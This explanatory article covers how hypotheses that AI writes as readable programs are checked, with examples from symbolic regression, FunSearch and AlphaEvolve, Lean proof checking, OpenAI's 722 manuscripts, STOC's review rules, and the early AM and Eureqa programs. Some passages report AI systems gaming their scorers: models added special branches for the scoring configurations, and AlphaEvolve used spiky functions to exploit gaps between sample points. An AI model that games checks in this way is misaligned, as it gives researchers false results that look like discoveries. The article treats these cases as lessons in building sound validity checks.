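# Checking scientific hypotheses that AI writes as readable programs: validity and safety in automated discovery

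## What it means for a program to state a hypothesis, and how one is checked

Automated discovery is the use of computers to find laws, rules and mechanisms in data. Researchers built the first systems in the 1970s. Interest later faded, returned around 2009 with software that searches for formulas, and has grown quickly since language models became able to write working code. Much of this software outputs a short program, such as an equation in Python, a decision rule a few lines long, or a model of how an animal chooses between two levers. A *learned program* is a short, human-readable program that is produced by an automated search over data and that people read as a hypothesis about how something works.

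In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, a survey of language models in research, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat machine-generated hypotheses as candidates that await human verification. They reserve the word "discovery" for knowledge that is new and that outsiders can verify. Verification is easy in some fields and very hard in others. A computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, but it cannot determine from past records alone whether a rule for treating patients is safe. Mistakes also do more harm in some fields than in others. A wrong equation for a falling ball wastes a few hours of work, while a wrong rule for sorting hospital patients can send a sick person home.

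### A two-line program for free fall

The falling ball is a good place to start, because everybody knows roughly what the answer should be.

```python
def height(t, h0, v0, g=9.8):
    return h0 + v0*t - 0.5*g*t**2
```

The function takes a time in seconds, a starting height and a starting velocity, and returns the ball's height in metres. In the function, `g` represents gravity, and a reader can look it up, dispute it or change it. A table of measured heights would also give the height for the drops it lists, and a neural network with thousands of weights could give it for drops in between, but neither has a part that anyone could identify as gravity.

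Accepting the program as true means accepting a mechanism in which a single influence acts on the ball, with the same strength all the way down. Mass, size and material are not among the inputs, so the hypothesis includes the claim that they make no difference. The program also predicts what will happen under conditions nobody has measured. A ball released at rest from 20 metres should land after 2.0 seconds on Earth, and after 5.0 seconds on the Moon, where `g` is about 1.6.

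de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, compared ideas like this one with real drops. Their data came from a bridge in Vancouver in June 2013: eleven balls, two drops each from about 35 metres, and a hand-held iPad filming at 15 frames a second. (They left out the bowling ball, whose first recording was corrupt.) For a 35-metre fall the two-line program gives a landing speed of about 26 metres per second, whatever the ball. The golf ball and the baseball reached 26.6. The four whiffle balls, which are light plastic balls with holes in them, never got past 17. So the claim hidden in the input list is false for balls in air, and a better program needs a term for drag.

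### How a search finds such a program

A person could add the drag term by hand. *Symbolic regression* automates this by searching for both the form and the constants of a formula that fits the data. de Silva and colleagues used a method that starts with a fixed set of terms, in their case the products and powers of height and velocity up to the third degree, and removes those that contribute little. A *language-model search* does not use a fixed set of terms. Instead, a language model writes whole programs, a scorer ranks them, and the best are given back to the model as examples for its next attempt.

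*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of this loop. In each round, the language model receives a description of the scientific problem and its variables, the scoring code, and two programs from earlier rounds. It replies with four "skeletons", functions whose form is complete but whose constants are blank. For a falling ball, one skeleton might set acceleration equal to an unknown constant plus another unknown constant times velocity. The system runs each skeleton and drops any that crash or take too long. An ordinary numerical optimiser then fills in the blanks with the values that best fit the data.

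Each program then receives a *score*, which the search maximizes. In LLM-SR, the score is the average squared gap between predicted and measured values, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The store is divided into several pools that evolve separately, so that one early success does not crowd out every other idea. A program enters the store only if it beats the best one in its own pool. To start the next round, the system picks a pool at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. Shojaee and colleagues ran about 2,500 rounds per problem, producing some 10,000 candidates, and took the highest-scoring program as the result.

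How the work is divided between the language model and the optimiser matters a lot. On one problem, an artificial oscillator, the full loop reached an error of about 0.0000002, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. The error was 0.38 when the language model had to write the constants itself, and 0.10 when it wrote skeletons but got no feedback from earlier rounds.

Newer systems keep the same plan. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop with Python templates, free coefficients, a filter for invalid programs and a store that protects variety. At the end, the highest-scoring equation counts as the discovered law. The system's designers infer this from a score that measures how well the equation predicts, which doesn't establish that it is the law.

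People also shape the answer before the search starts by choosing the *primitives*, the ready-made functions that a learned program may call. A primitive can be as small as addition or as large as a neural network. *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) describes another formula search on the same Vancouver drops, which allowed logarithms and hyperbolic cosines because of prior knowledge about what the law might be. When drag grows with the square of speed, the exact formula for height contains the logarithm of a hyperbolic cosine, so a search that can use both functions starts closer to that theory.

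### What a check can answer

Suppose the search has finished and somebody is holding the winning program. There are six things worth asking about it, and each takes more work to answer than the one before:

1. Does it run, and does it obey the rules of the experiment?
2. Does it fit the data that the search used?
3. Does it predict *held-out data*, meaning data of the same kind that played no part in the search?
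4. Does it survive an *out-of-distribution test*, on data from other places, ranges or conditions?
5. Does any rival structure fit just as well?
6. When someone changes the supposed cause, does the effect change as the program predicts?

A *validity check* tests whether a program obeys the rules of the experiment, regardless of its score. Broken rules are harder to catch than crashes because breaking them often improves the score. For example, a program that is supposed to predict a ball's height at one second would break the rules if it read the recorded height at 1.1 seconds, but its predictions would look very accurate. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) documents this problem in a search for faster programs for graphics processors. Language models proposed the code, and the search kept whatever scored better on a known set of configurations. About 30% of the accepted improvements failed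 to carry over to a configuration the search had never used. Some of these programs contained a special branch for the configurations used for scoring, which the models had added without being asked.

A close fit is weak evidence for a hypothesis because the search selects for fit. de Silva and colleagues fitted four equations to each ball: constant acceleration, constant acceleration with drag proportional to speed, the same equation with an added term in speed squared, and an equation with many terms. For the golf ball, all four followed the recorded fall closely. Held-out data distinguished them better. The researchers fitted each equation to one drop and used it to predict the same ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other drop. Adding drag cut the error substantially, but adding the squared term made almost no difference, and the equation with many terms did slightly worse.

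They then ran the forecasts on to 15 seconds, about five times as long as the real falls. The curves separated after six or seven seconds, and the sprawling equation for the golf ball fell towards minus infinity. Since no ball had actually fallen for 15 seconds, this showed where the equations disagree but not which is right. An out-of-distribution test needs data from outside the original range. Shojaee and colleagues had such data for a simulated bacterial culture, since they had written the true growth equation themselves. Inside the range of conditions used in the search, the equations from PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, and LLM-SR, running on GPT-3.5, had similar errors of 0.04 and 0.02. Outside that range, LLM-SR's error rose to 0.03 and PySR's to 1.01, which is no better than guessing the average.

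A program can pass all of these tests and still have the wrong structure or constants. A structure or constant is *identifiable* from a set of data if no alternative would have produced the same data within measurement error. Identifiability depends on the experiment as well as the model, so when a structure or constant is not identifiable, better measurements might make it so, but a longer search will not.

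The equations found for the Vancouver ball drops were readable and made sensible predictions, but they got the physics wrong. According to standard fluid dynamics, the balls spent most of their fall in conditions where drag grows roughly with the square of speed. Once the researchers had forced the search to use the same terms for every ball, it returned drag proportional to speed. Its equations gave gravitational accelerations from 6.7 to 9.8 metres per second squared, depending on the ball. The golf ball's drag coefficient changed sign between the first drop and the second, so in one of them air resistance would speed the ball up. Language-model searches are open to the same failure. In the ball drops, the noise in the video was about as large as the effect in question.

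The search method is also partly responsible. When de Silva and colleagues simulated balls with a small squared term and no noise, their method still missed the term because it discards small coefficients by design. When they relaxed that rule, spurious terms came in as well. It is worth checking whether the search would have detected a difference between two theories before concluding that the data cannot separate them.

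A different experiment would settle the matter. De Silva and colleagues suggest using a denser fluid or a large ball with little mass, either of which would make the squared term large enough for the camera to detect. Changing the supposed cause and observing the effect also guards against mistaking something correlated with the cause for the cause itself. In the Vancouver data, denser balls tended to land sooner, so a program that predicted landing time from density would have done fairly well except on the basketballs, which have a low density but landed about as early as the densest ball. Somebody who suspected density could fill a whiffle ball with sand, seal a second one without filling it, and drop both. Without such a test, one can conclude from good predictions only that they will probably stay good under similar conditions.

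### What shortness guarantees

There is an old argument that short programs deserve more trust than long ones, and part of it is a theorem. Take programs that answer yes or no, for instance to the question whether a ball will land within three seconds. Suppose one of them is wrong on a fraction *e* of all cases. The chance that it nevertheless gets *m* independent examples right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *m* times, which is at most exp(−*em*). There are no more than 2 to the power *L* programs that are *L* bits long. So the chance that any program of that length with an error above *e* fits all the examples is at most 2^*L* × exp(−*em*). Set this equal to a small number *d*, solve for *e*, and the result is that, with probability 1 − *d*, a program of *L* bits that fits all *m* examples has

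error ≤ (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*

If *L* = 200 bits, which is 25 characters of plain text or about the length of the free-fall formula, and *d* = 0.05, the numerator is 138.6 + 3.0. With 4,000 examples, the error is at most 3.5%. With 100 examples, the formula gives 142%, which is uninformative because no program can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions: the labels must be free of noise, the true rule must be among the candidates, and the examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. If nobody fixed the program's length in advance, an extra term raises the 3.5% to 3.8%. The bit count must also include any constants fitted to the data, and a one-word call to a neural network counts as short only if the network was complete before anyone looked at the examples.

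Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only new data of the same kind. Four thousand drops from one bridge support a conclusion about the next drop from that bridge, but not about a drop on the Moon. The bound also doesn't show whether the program describes the right mechanism. It would hold just as well for a program that predicted landing times from the colour of the ball, as long as colour and landing time went together in every example and continued to do so.

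In practice, programs often do much better than the bound guarantees. Singhal and colleagues asked language models to find rules behind strings of digits, such as "this number is prime" or "these ten hidden positions contain an odd number of ones". The model saw 100 examples and wrote up to five programs, and another 100 examples were used to choose one. When the model was GPT-5 and could run code, the chosen program was right on all 10,000 fresh test cases in 10 of 13 tasks. For rules of that length, the bound guarantees nothing at 200 examples, so the evidence that the programs were right came from the test cases. In an out-of-distribution test, the examples were 10 digits long and the test strings had up to 100 digits. Several of the programs kept working, while neural networks trained on the same examples fell to chance accuracy.

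### What selection does to a score

The bound accounts for the size of the search by counting every program that could have won. Reported scores usually don't include this correction. Suppose 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes/no questions by flipping a coin. On average they get 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 1,000 will be a little over three standard deviations above the average, with a score of about 66. With 10,000 programs, the number of candidates in a single LLM-SR run, the best will score about 69. This is the *selection effect*, the inflation of a score that comes from reporting the best of many candidates, and it can occur without any cheating and even when every candidate is guessing.

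The best score from guessing falls as the number of questions grows. On 10,000 questions, the best of 1,000 guessers gets about 51.6% right. Singhal and colleagues give a general formula for the worst case, in which choosing the best of *k* candidates on *n* examples can increase the error by as much as 2√(ln(4*k*/*d*)/(2*n*)). For 1,000 candidates, with *d* again at 0.05, that is 48 percentage points when *n* is 100 and 5 when *n* is 10,000. The formula only applies if the scores on those examples never influenced what the model wrote. A language-model search violates this condition by design, because it improves by sending scores back to the model.

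Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured what happens when such a loop reuses the same questions every round. Their language models rewrote their own instructions instead of writing scientific equations, but the loops also kept whatever scored better. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse, so many of the apparent improvements were luck. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better results over whole runs.

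The remedy that worked was to report progress by scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the bias on average, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A score from a search therefore means little unless readers know how many candidates the search tried, on how many examples, and whether anyone tested the winner on new ones. The same applies to AI systems that run a whole study and can choose among many analyses before writing one up.

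### What it costs to ask for a program

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between asking a model for a program and asking only for the answer. It uses the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver must produce the "after" grid for a new case. In one group of runs, the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash had to produce only the grid. In another, it had to write a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. A program counted as an explanation of a puzzle if it reproduced all the worked examples.

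Asking for the grid alone solved 93 puzzles, while the best method that had to produce programs solved 68. The comparison somewhat favours the answer-only runs because they used more calls to the model, but this does not explain the whole gap. No program-writing method the researchers tried could solve 21 of the puzzles that the answer-only runs solved. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap grew to more than 30 puzzles at every budget of model calls. Requiring a checkable answer may therefore lose more solutions as models improve, at least on puzzles like these, although the answers could have come from either model's training data.

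Programs partly make up for this because they can be run on the worked examples, so the system can detect when it has an explanation and stop. Stopping once it had two explanations that gave different answers for the new case saved 38% of the budget when the model wrote one program after another, and 49% when an evolutionary search also recombined them. Recombining programs needs no further calls to the model, and starting from two programs, it solved about nine more puzzles than those two programs alone. Programs that failed the worked examples almost never got the new case right, so the examples are also a good filter.

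Passing them was much less informative. The system found an explanation for 106 of the 120 puzzles but solved at most 68. For at least 38 puzzles, then, a reader could have believed a program that accounted for every example but was wrong. The examples were compatible with more than one rule, which is the identifiability problem again. Stopping at the first explanation saved 73% of the budget but solved ten fewer puzzles, because the first rule that fits is often wrong.

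Readability lets a reader check a program, but the reader still has to compare the program with something else, such as a known law, a rule of the experiment or a new measurement. de Silva and colleagues could dismiss a height-dependent force in their first equations as spurious because they already knew the physics of falling balls. They point out that younger fields may have no such reference.

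Readers can also believe readable code for bad reasons. Shojaee and colleagues count it as an advantage of LLM-SR that its programs label terms as driving, damping and restoring forces. Those labels may well be correct, but the program's score is no evidence for them, because renaming every variable at random would leave the score unchanged. The labels come from the language model's general knowledge of what such equations tend to look like, and a reader who finds them plausible is often relying on the same textbooks.

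Following up on what one reads in a program can be very useful. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also searched for decoders, programs that work out which errors have struck a quantum computer's memory. For comparison, they rewrote a standard decoder in the same small vocabulary as their candidates. The rewritten decoder had a damping setting that the usual software package does not expose to its users. Turning this setting on in a fast version of the decoder cut the error rate from 48% to 5%.

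## Programs a computer can check exactly: constructions and proofs in mathematics

In some parts of mathematics, a learned program builds the object whose existence is in question. A computer can check the result exactly, because the check involves no measurement and therefore no noise. The best-known early example is FunSearch, a language-model search that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Other researchers later adapted it to model how people and animals choose. One of its first results concerned cap sets.

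### Cap sets and FunSearch

The cap set problem is about points with *n* coordinates, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all equal or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no such line. Of the nine points in two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) make up a cap set. Adding (2,2) would create a line with (0,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be in each dimension.

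FunSearch did not ask its language model for a list of points. People wrote a fixed builder, which goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. A very simple one would be:

```python
def priority(point):
    return -point.count(2)
```

This puts the points without any 2s first. The builder accepts all of them, since three values that are each 0 or 1 can never be all different. It then rejects every other point, because each one completes a line with two points already in the set. The resulting cap set has 2^*n* points. That is 16 points in four dimensions, where the largest possible cap set has 20, and 256 in eight dimensions. FunSearch's evolved priority functions reached 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record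 was 496.

Running the program settles whether the construction is valid. For any two points, exactly one third point completes a line. A checker can therefore compute the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs among the 512 points and confirm that it is not in the set. The arithmetic uses only whole numbers, so there is no rounding, and the result does not depend on how the points were found.

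Exact checking also removes the selection effect. FunSearch drew millions of samples from its language model, according to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, but a valid cap set stays valid however many attempts failed before it. The check proves only that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points. A search that fails to find one with 513 does not prove that none exists.

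### Gaps in the scorer

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code and can take hours to test a single candidate. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They mostly used it to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best object it found. People can learn little from reading these programs, and some of the objects are also hard to understand. One record-setting function, for example, consists of 50,000 steps. This makes the results harder to interpret but doesn't affect their validity, because the checker examines only the object.

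The results then depend on the scorer, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly found loopholes in it. The clearest case was the first problem the researchers attempted. Take a positive function whose graph encloses an area of 1, slide a copy of it sideways by some distance between 0 and 1, multiply the two, and measure the area under the product. The problem is to find how large this area can be at the distance where it is smallest. Mathematicians had already proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411, yet AlphaEvolve always ended up with impossibly high scores. The scorer estimated areas by evaluating functions at a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by proposing highly irregular functions. For example, a function with thin spikes at those points would seem to enclose more area than it does.

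The researchers did not return to this problem, but they say they would fix it by allowing only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked on several related problems. The area under such a function is a finite sum, so a program could not exploit gaps between sample points. They were also lucky that the cheating was so obvious, because an equally false score of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery.

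Similar loopholes arose when scorers tested a condition such as "this function is never negative" only at selected points, or relied on answers from cheap language models.

Rounding causes subtler trouble. Computers usually keep about 16 digits of a number and drop the rest, so a condition that fails by a tiny amount can appear to hold. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues wrote two scorers, a fast one with ordinary rounding and a slower one that used exact fractions. For kissing numbers they relied on a mathematical argument instead. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the known minimum in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593, using a scorer that added up the overlaps between the balls. Rounding means that this total rarely reaches zero exactly.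 The researchers therefore accepted totals below about 10^−20 and then proved that a slight adjustment gives an arrangement with no overlap at all. (The best upper limit in eleven dimensions is 868, so 593 may be far from the final answer.)

The same idea works for much larger calculations. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve improved a program that takes about five hours to compute an upper limit on that growth. In a separate step, the researchers rounded the program's answer to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. Since logarithms are not fractions, the researchers replaced each one with a fraction whose error could make the upper limit slightly higher but not false.

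Exact arithmetic does not help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve project in algebraic geometry where revising the set-up until the score matched the mathematical goal took the most time. No program can check that match, because the goal exists only in the mathematicians' heads until they write it down.

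### From many cases to all of them

A cap set in eight dimensions gives a lower bound on how large such sets can be in that dimension. But mathematicians usually want statements about infinitely many cases, which no computer can check one by one.

One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied shows how to get from one to the other. Take a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds such a set for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The scorer tried it on many large primes. Another AI system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the number of points:

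*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

For *p* = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points. The researchers compared such formulas with actual counts for several primes, which gave them some confidence. To be certain, they had a third system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a formal proof. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, and they also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand.

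The formal proof was written for Lean, the most popular *proof checker* among mathematicians. A proof checker is software that verifies every step of a formally written proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes it in *Lean* as a programming language for writing both definitions and proofs, so a Lean proof is itself a program. A small core called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Kernels can have bugs, and de Moura wrote up one in Lean's kernel in August 2026, but anyone can export a proof and check it with separate software. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as stated, regardless of the proof's length or whether a person or a language model wrote it.

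Length used to be the main obstacle to formal proofs. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Nobody will read the whole proof, but that isn't necessary as long as someone reads the statement at the end and the definitions it uses.

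### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

That reading is harder than it sounds. Suppose somebody wants to prove an upper limit on the size of cap sets and begins with this definition in Lean:

```lean
def IsCapSet {n : ℕ} (S : Set (Fin n → ZMod 3)) : Prop :=
  ∀ a ∈ S, ∀ b ∈ S, ∀ c ∈ S, a + b + c ≠ 0
```

The first line introduces a set `S` of points with *n* coordinates, in an arithmetic where only 0, 1 and 2 exist and 3 counts as 0. The second line requires that no three points `a`, `b` and `c` in the set add up to zero. This looks right because the three points of a line always add up to zero in this arithmetic. In each coordinate, their values are either all equal, which gives 0, 3 or 6, or all different, which gives 3.

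The definition mistakenly allows `a`, `b` and `c` to be the same point. Adding three copies of any point gives zero, so any set with a point in it breaks the rule, and only the empty set counts as a "cap set". It is then easy to prove that every cap set in eight dimensions has fewer than ten points. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the statement is true of the objects that the definition describes. But the theorem is false under the usual meaning of "cap set", because the two-line priority function above gives a cap set with 256 points.

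Requiring `a`, `b` and `c` to differ from one another fixes the definition. Testing a definition on a known example is a good way to catch such a mistake. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, for example, but nobody could prove this under the faulty definition.

Other misstatements are discovered because they can't be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* greater than zero satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A careless version in Lean covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will ever pass. A completed proof therefore rules out every mistake that makes a statement false, but not one that makes it too easy to prove.

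People also need to check the axioms, which are the assumptions a proof relies on. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. It also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing argument. Both are easy to detect because a single command lists everything a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so anything else on the list requires an explanation.

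Some statements require far more reading than others. In 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the zeta function already defined in mathlib, Lean's main library, which leaves little room for error. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena estimates that the definitions that matter there take up about 5,600 lines, in a library that AI wrote, and knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is good evidence, for the reason that Fermat's theorem illustrates, but the faulty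 cap set would have passed the same test.

A wrong definition in a shared library can affect every theorem later built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large-scale effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that had invalidated an argument in one manuscript; the other two used a construction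 that depended on it.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena. A proof checker catches sign errors, because the step after the error no longer follows. The withdrawals therefore don't count against the formally checked results, but they do show what can go wrong in the rest and how one mistake can spread. Leech and colleagues point out that the release's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. They also count 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

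A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but Xena found that the central theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Readers can rely on that corollary, which is impressive in its own right, but for the conjecture they still have to rely on the written argument. OpenAI had said that the code went with the papers and had not claimed that it proved every main result.

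For the other theorems with code, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed any match. In mid-November, Xena reported that nobody had yet run all the necessary tests for many papers, but that there was no reason to expect failures. Running the code sometimes requires an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the check went ahead only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

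With a proof checker, it doesn't matter that the model tried 4,000 problems, just as the number of attempts didn't matter under the exact test for cap sets. It does matter for the papers without code, because a written proof has to convince a reader or another model, and choosing the most convincing of many arguments also favours errors that are hard to spot. Most of these papers may well be right, but a reader who wants to build on one has to check its proof by reading it, and there are hundreds of them.

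### Who checks the rest

Peer review depends on volunteers, who are running short of time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. The public list for its 2027 meeting shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader.

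The committee had expected something like this and adopted experimental rules, which it defends in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee says AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. It fears receiving more submissions than it can discuss properly. It also expects more mediocre papers, because newcomers who don't know the field's standards won't hold back weak work as regular authors do. And since a conference is a place to meet, the committee wants to avoid talks by speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

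Nobody may author more than five submissions. Authors are no longer anonymous, because the committee wants them to stand behind their work. Under the call for papers, they must all be human. The organisers post every submission publicly, partly to discourage unfinished drafts and partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

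The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and be visible in the recording. Authors may not use the video to correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

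STOC could therefore reject a correct theorem because its author can't explain it. That makes sense if the aim is to choose speakers, but it means that rejection is not evidence of an error. The video also does little to establish correctness, since somebody can explain the idea of a proof well and still miss a wrong sign on page 40. Lean would help catch that kind of error.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, supports named authors and sees the video as a useful obstacle to papers generated from a few prompts. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he also worries that the video will disadvantage non-native English speakers and worsen unconscious bias. He adds that the limit of five might hurt students whose advisers write many papers.

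## Two early discovery programs: the Automated Mathematician and Eureqa

A proof checker can confirm a theorem regardless of where it came from, but judging what a search program might find next requires knowing how much of its past success came from its designer. If the designer built known laws into the program, its rediscovery of those laws is no reason to trust it in a field where nobody knows the answer. Researchers have argued about the designer's contribution to both the Automated Mathematician, a 1970s program that seemed to invent arithmetic, and Eureqa, a 2009 program that seemed to discover the laws of mechanics.

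### Lists that became numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician (AM) as a doctoral project in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory, such as union, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to modify and what to examine next. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that within an hour AM had rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as unique factorisation. AM proposed these theorems after trying examples but did not prove them.

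AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traces how AM got from lists to numbers. Lenat had supplied a test of whether two lists are equal, and AM generalised it into a test of whether they have the same length. In a simplified Python version, the starting point looks like this:

```python
def list_equal(a, b):
    if not a or not b:
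        return not a and not b
    return a[0] == b[0] and list_equal(a[1:], b[1:])
```

The Automated Mathematician (AM) had a function that tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items, then doing the same with the rest of each list. Without the comparison `a[0] == b[0]`, the function only checks whether the lists have the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form in which lists of equal length would become identical, and replaced every item with the symbol T. A list of three items became T, T, T, and Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Joining two of them gives a list whose length is the sum of their lengths, so a reader can interpret joining as addition. AM later arrived at prime numbers and, by restricting addition to primes, at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

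Lenat's reading was correct in the sense that the shortened function returns "true" exactly when two lists have the same length. But Haase points out that it was Lenat who connected a row of Ts with the general idea of a quantity, by giving it that name. CANONIZE also recognised only a handful of relations that Lenat had fixed in advance. AM used it only once, for its most celebrated step, from lists to numbers, so the rule looks more like part of the answer than a method of discovery.

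Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the Automated Mathematician (AM) performed impressively but used obscure techniques, and that this obscurity made it a poor base for further research. Lenat had described AM's control structure as simply picking the top task from a list and trying to carry it out. But Ritchie and Hanna found that some heuristics were mixed into the control code, and that published versions of others relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". One rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so a user's interest could steer the search. They thought that unexplained procedures might account for much of AM's performance.

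In comments on a critique of AM, Lenat (1982) defended the description of the control structure but agreed that some of the rules were very large. He also agreed that the obscure parts, which wrote tiny Lisp programs and tried them out, were central to why AM worked.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same journal issue as Ritchie and Hanna's paper, Lenat and Brown went further and conceded that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can read as sophisticated mathematics. Lists are so close to elementary set theory and arithmetic that a small random change to a list program often gives another meaningful program. Lenat and Brown found this property interesting in itself and suggested looking for other languages in which short random programs tend to be useful.

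Lisp helped less with Eurisko, AM's successor, which was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. *EURISKO* reports that when Lenat applied the same kinds of small changes to heuristics, most of the resulting rules were useless. This is good evidence that much of AM's success came from the match between Lisp and mathematics. It also suggests a selection effect, because a mathematician who looks through hundreds of small programs will recognise the ones that resemble known mathematics and pass over the rest.

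AM's behaviour was interesting and new, but in 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called the program a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

### Looking for what stays constant

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, reported that their program had found laws of physics "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". They released the software as Eureqa later that year, and a company later sold it. *AI Feynman* (2019), which introduced a rival formula search, calls Eureqa by far the most successful of the earlier methods.

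The researchers used equipment from undergraduate physics teaching: one or two masses sliding between springs on a nearly frictionless air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion becomes chaotic at high energy. Cameras followed infrared markers on the moving parts. The researchers converted the positions into angles where necessary, smoothed them, and calculated velocities and accelerations. The program mutated and recombined formulas of up to 128 operations, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine.

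Eureqa mainly searched for invariants, quantities that stay constant while a system moves. A swinging pendulum speeds up as it falls and slows down as it rises, but its total energy stays the same, apart from losses to friction.

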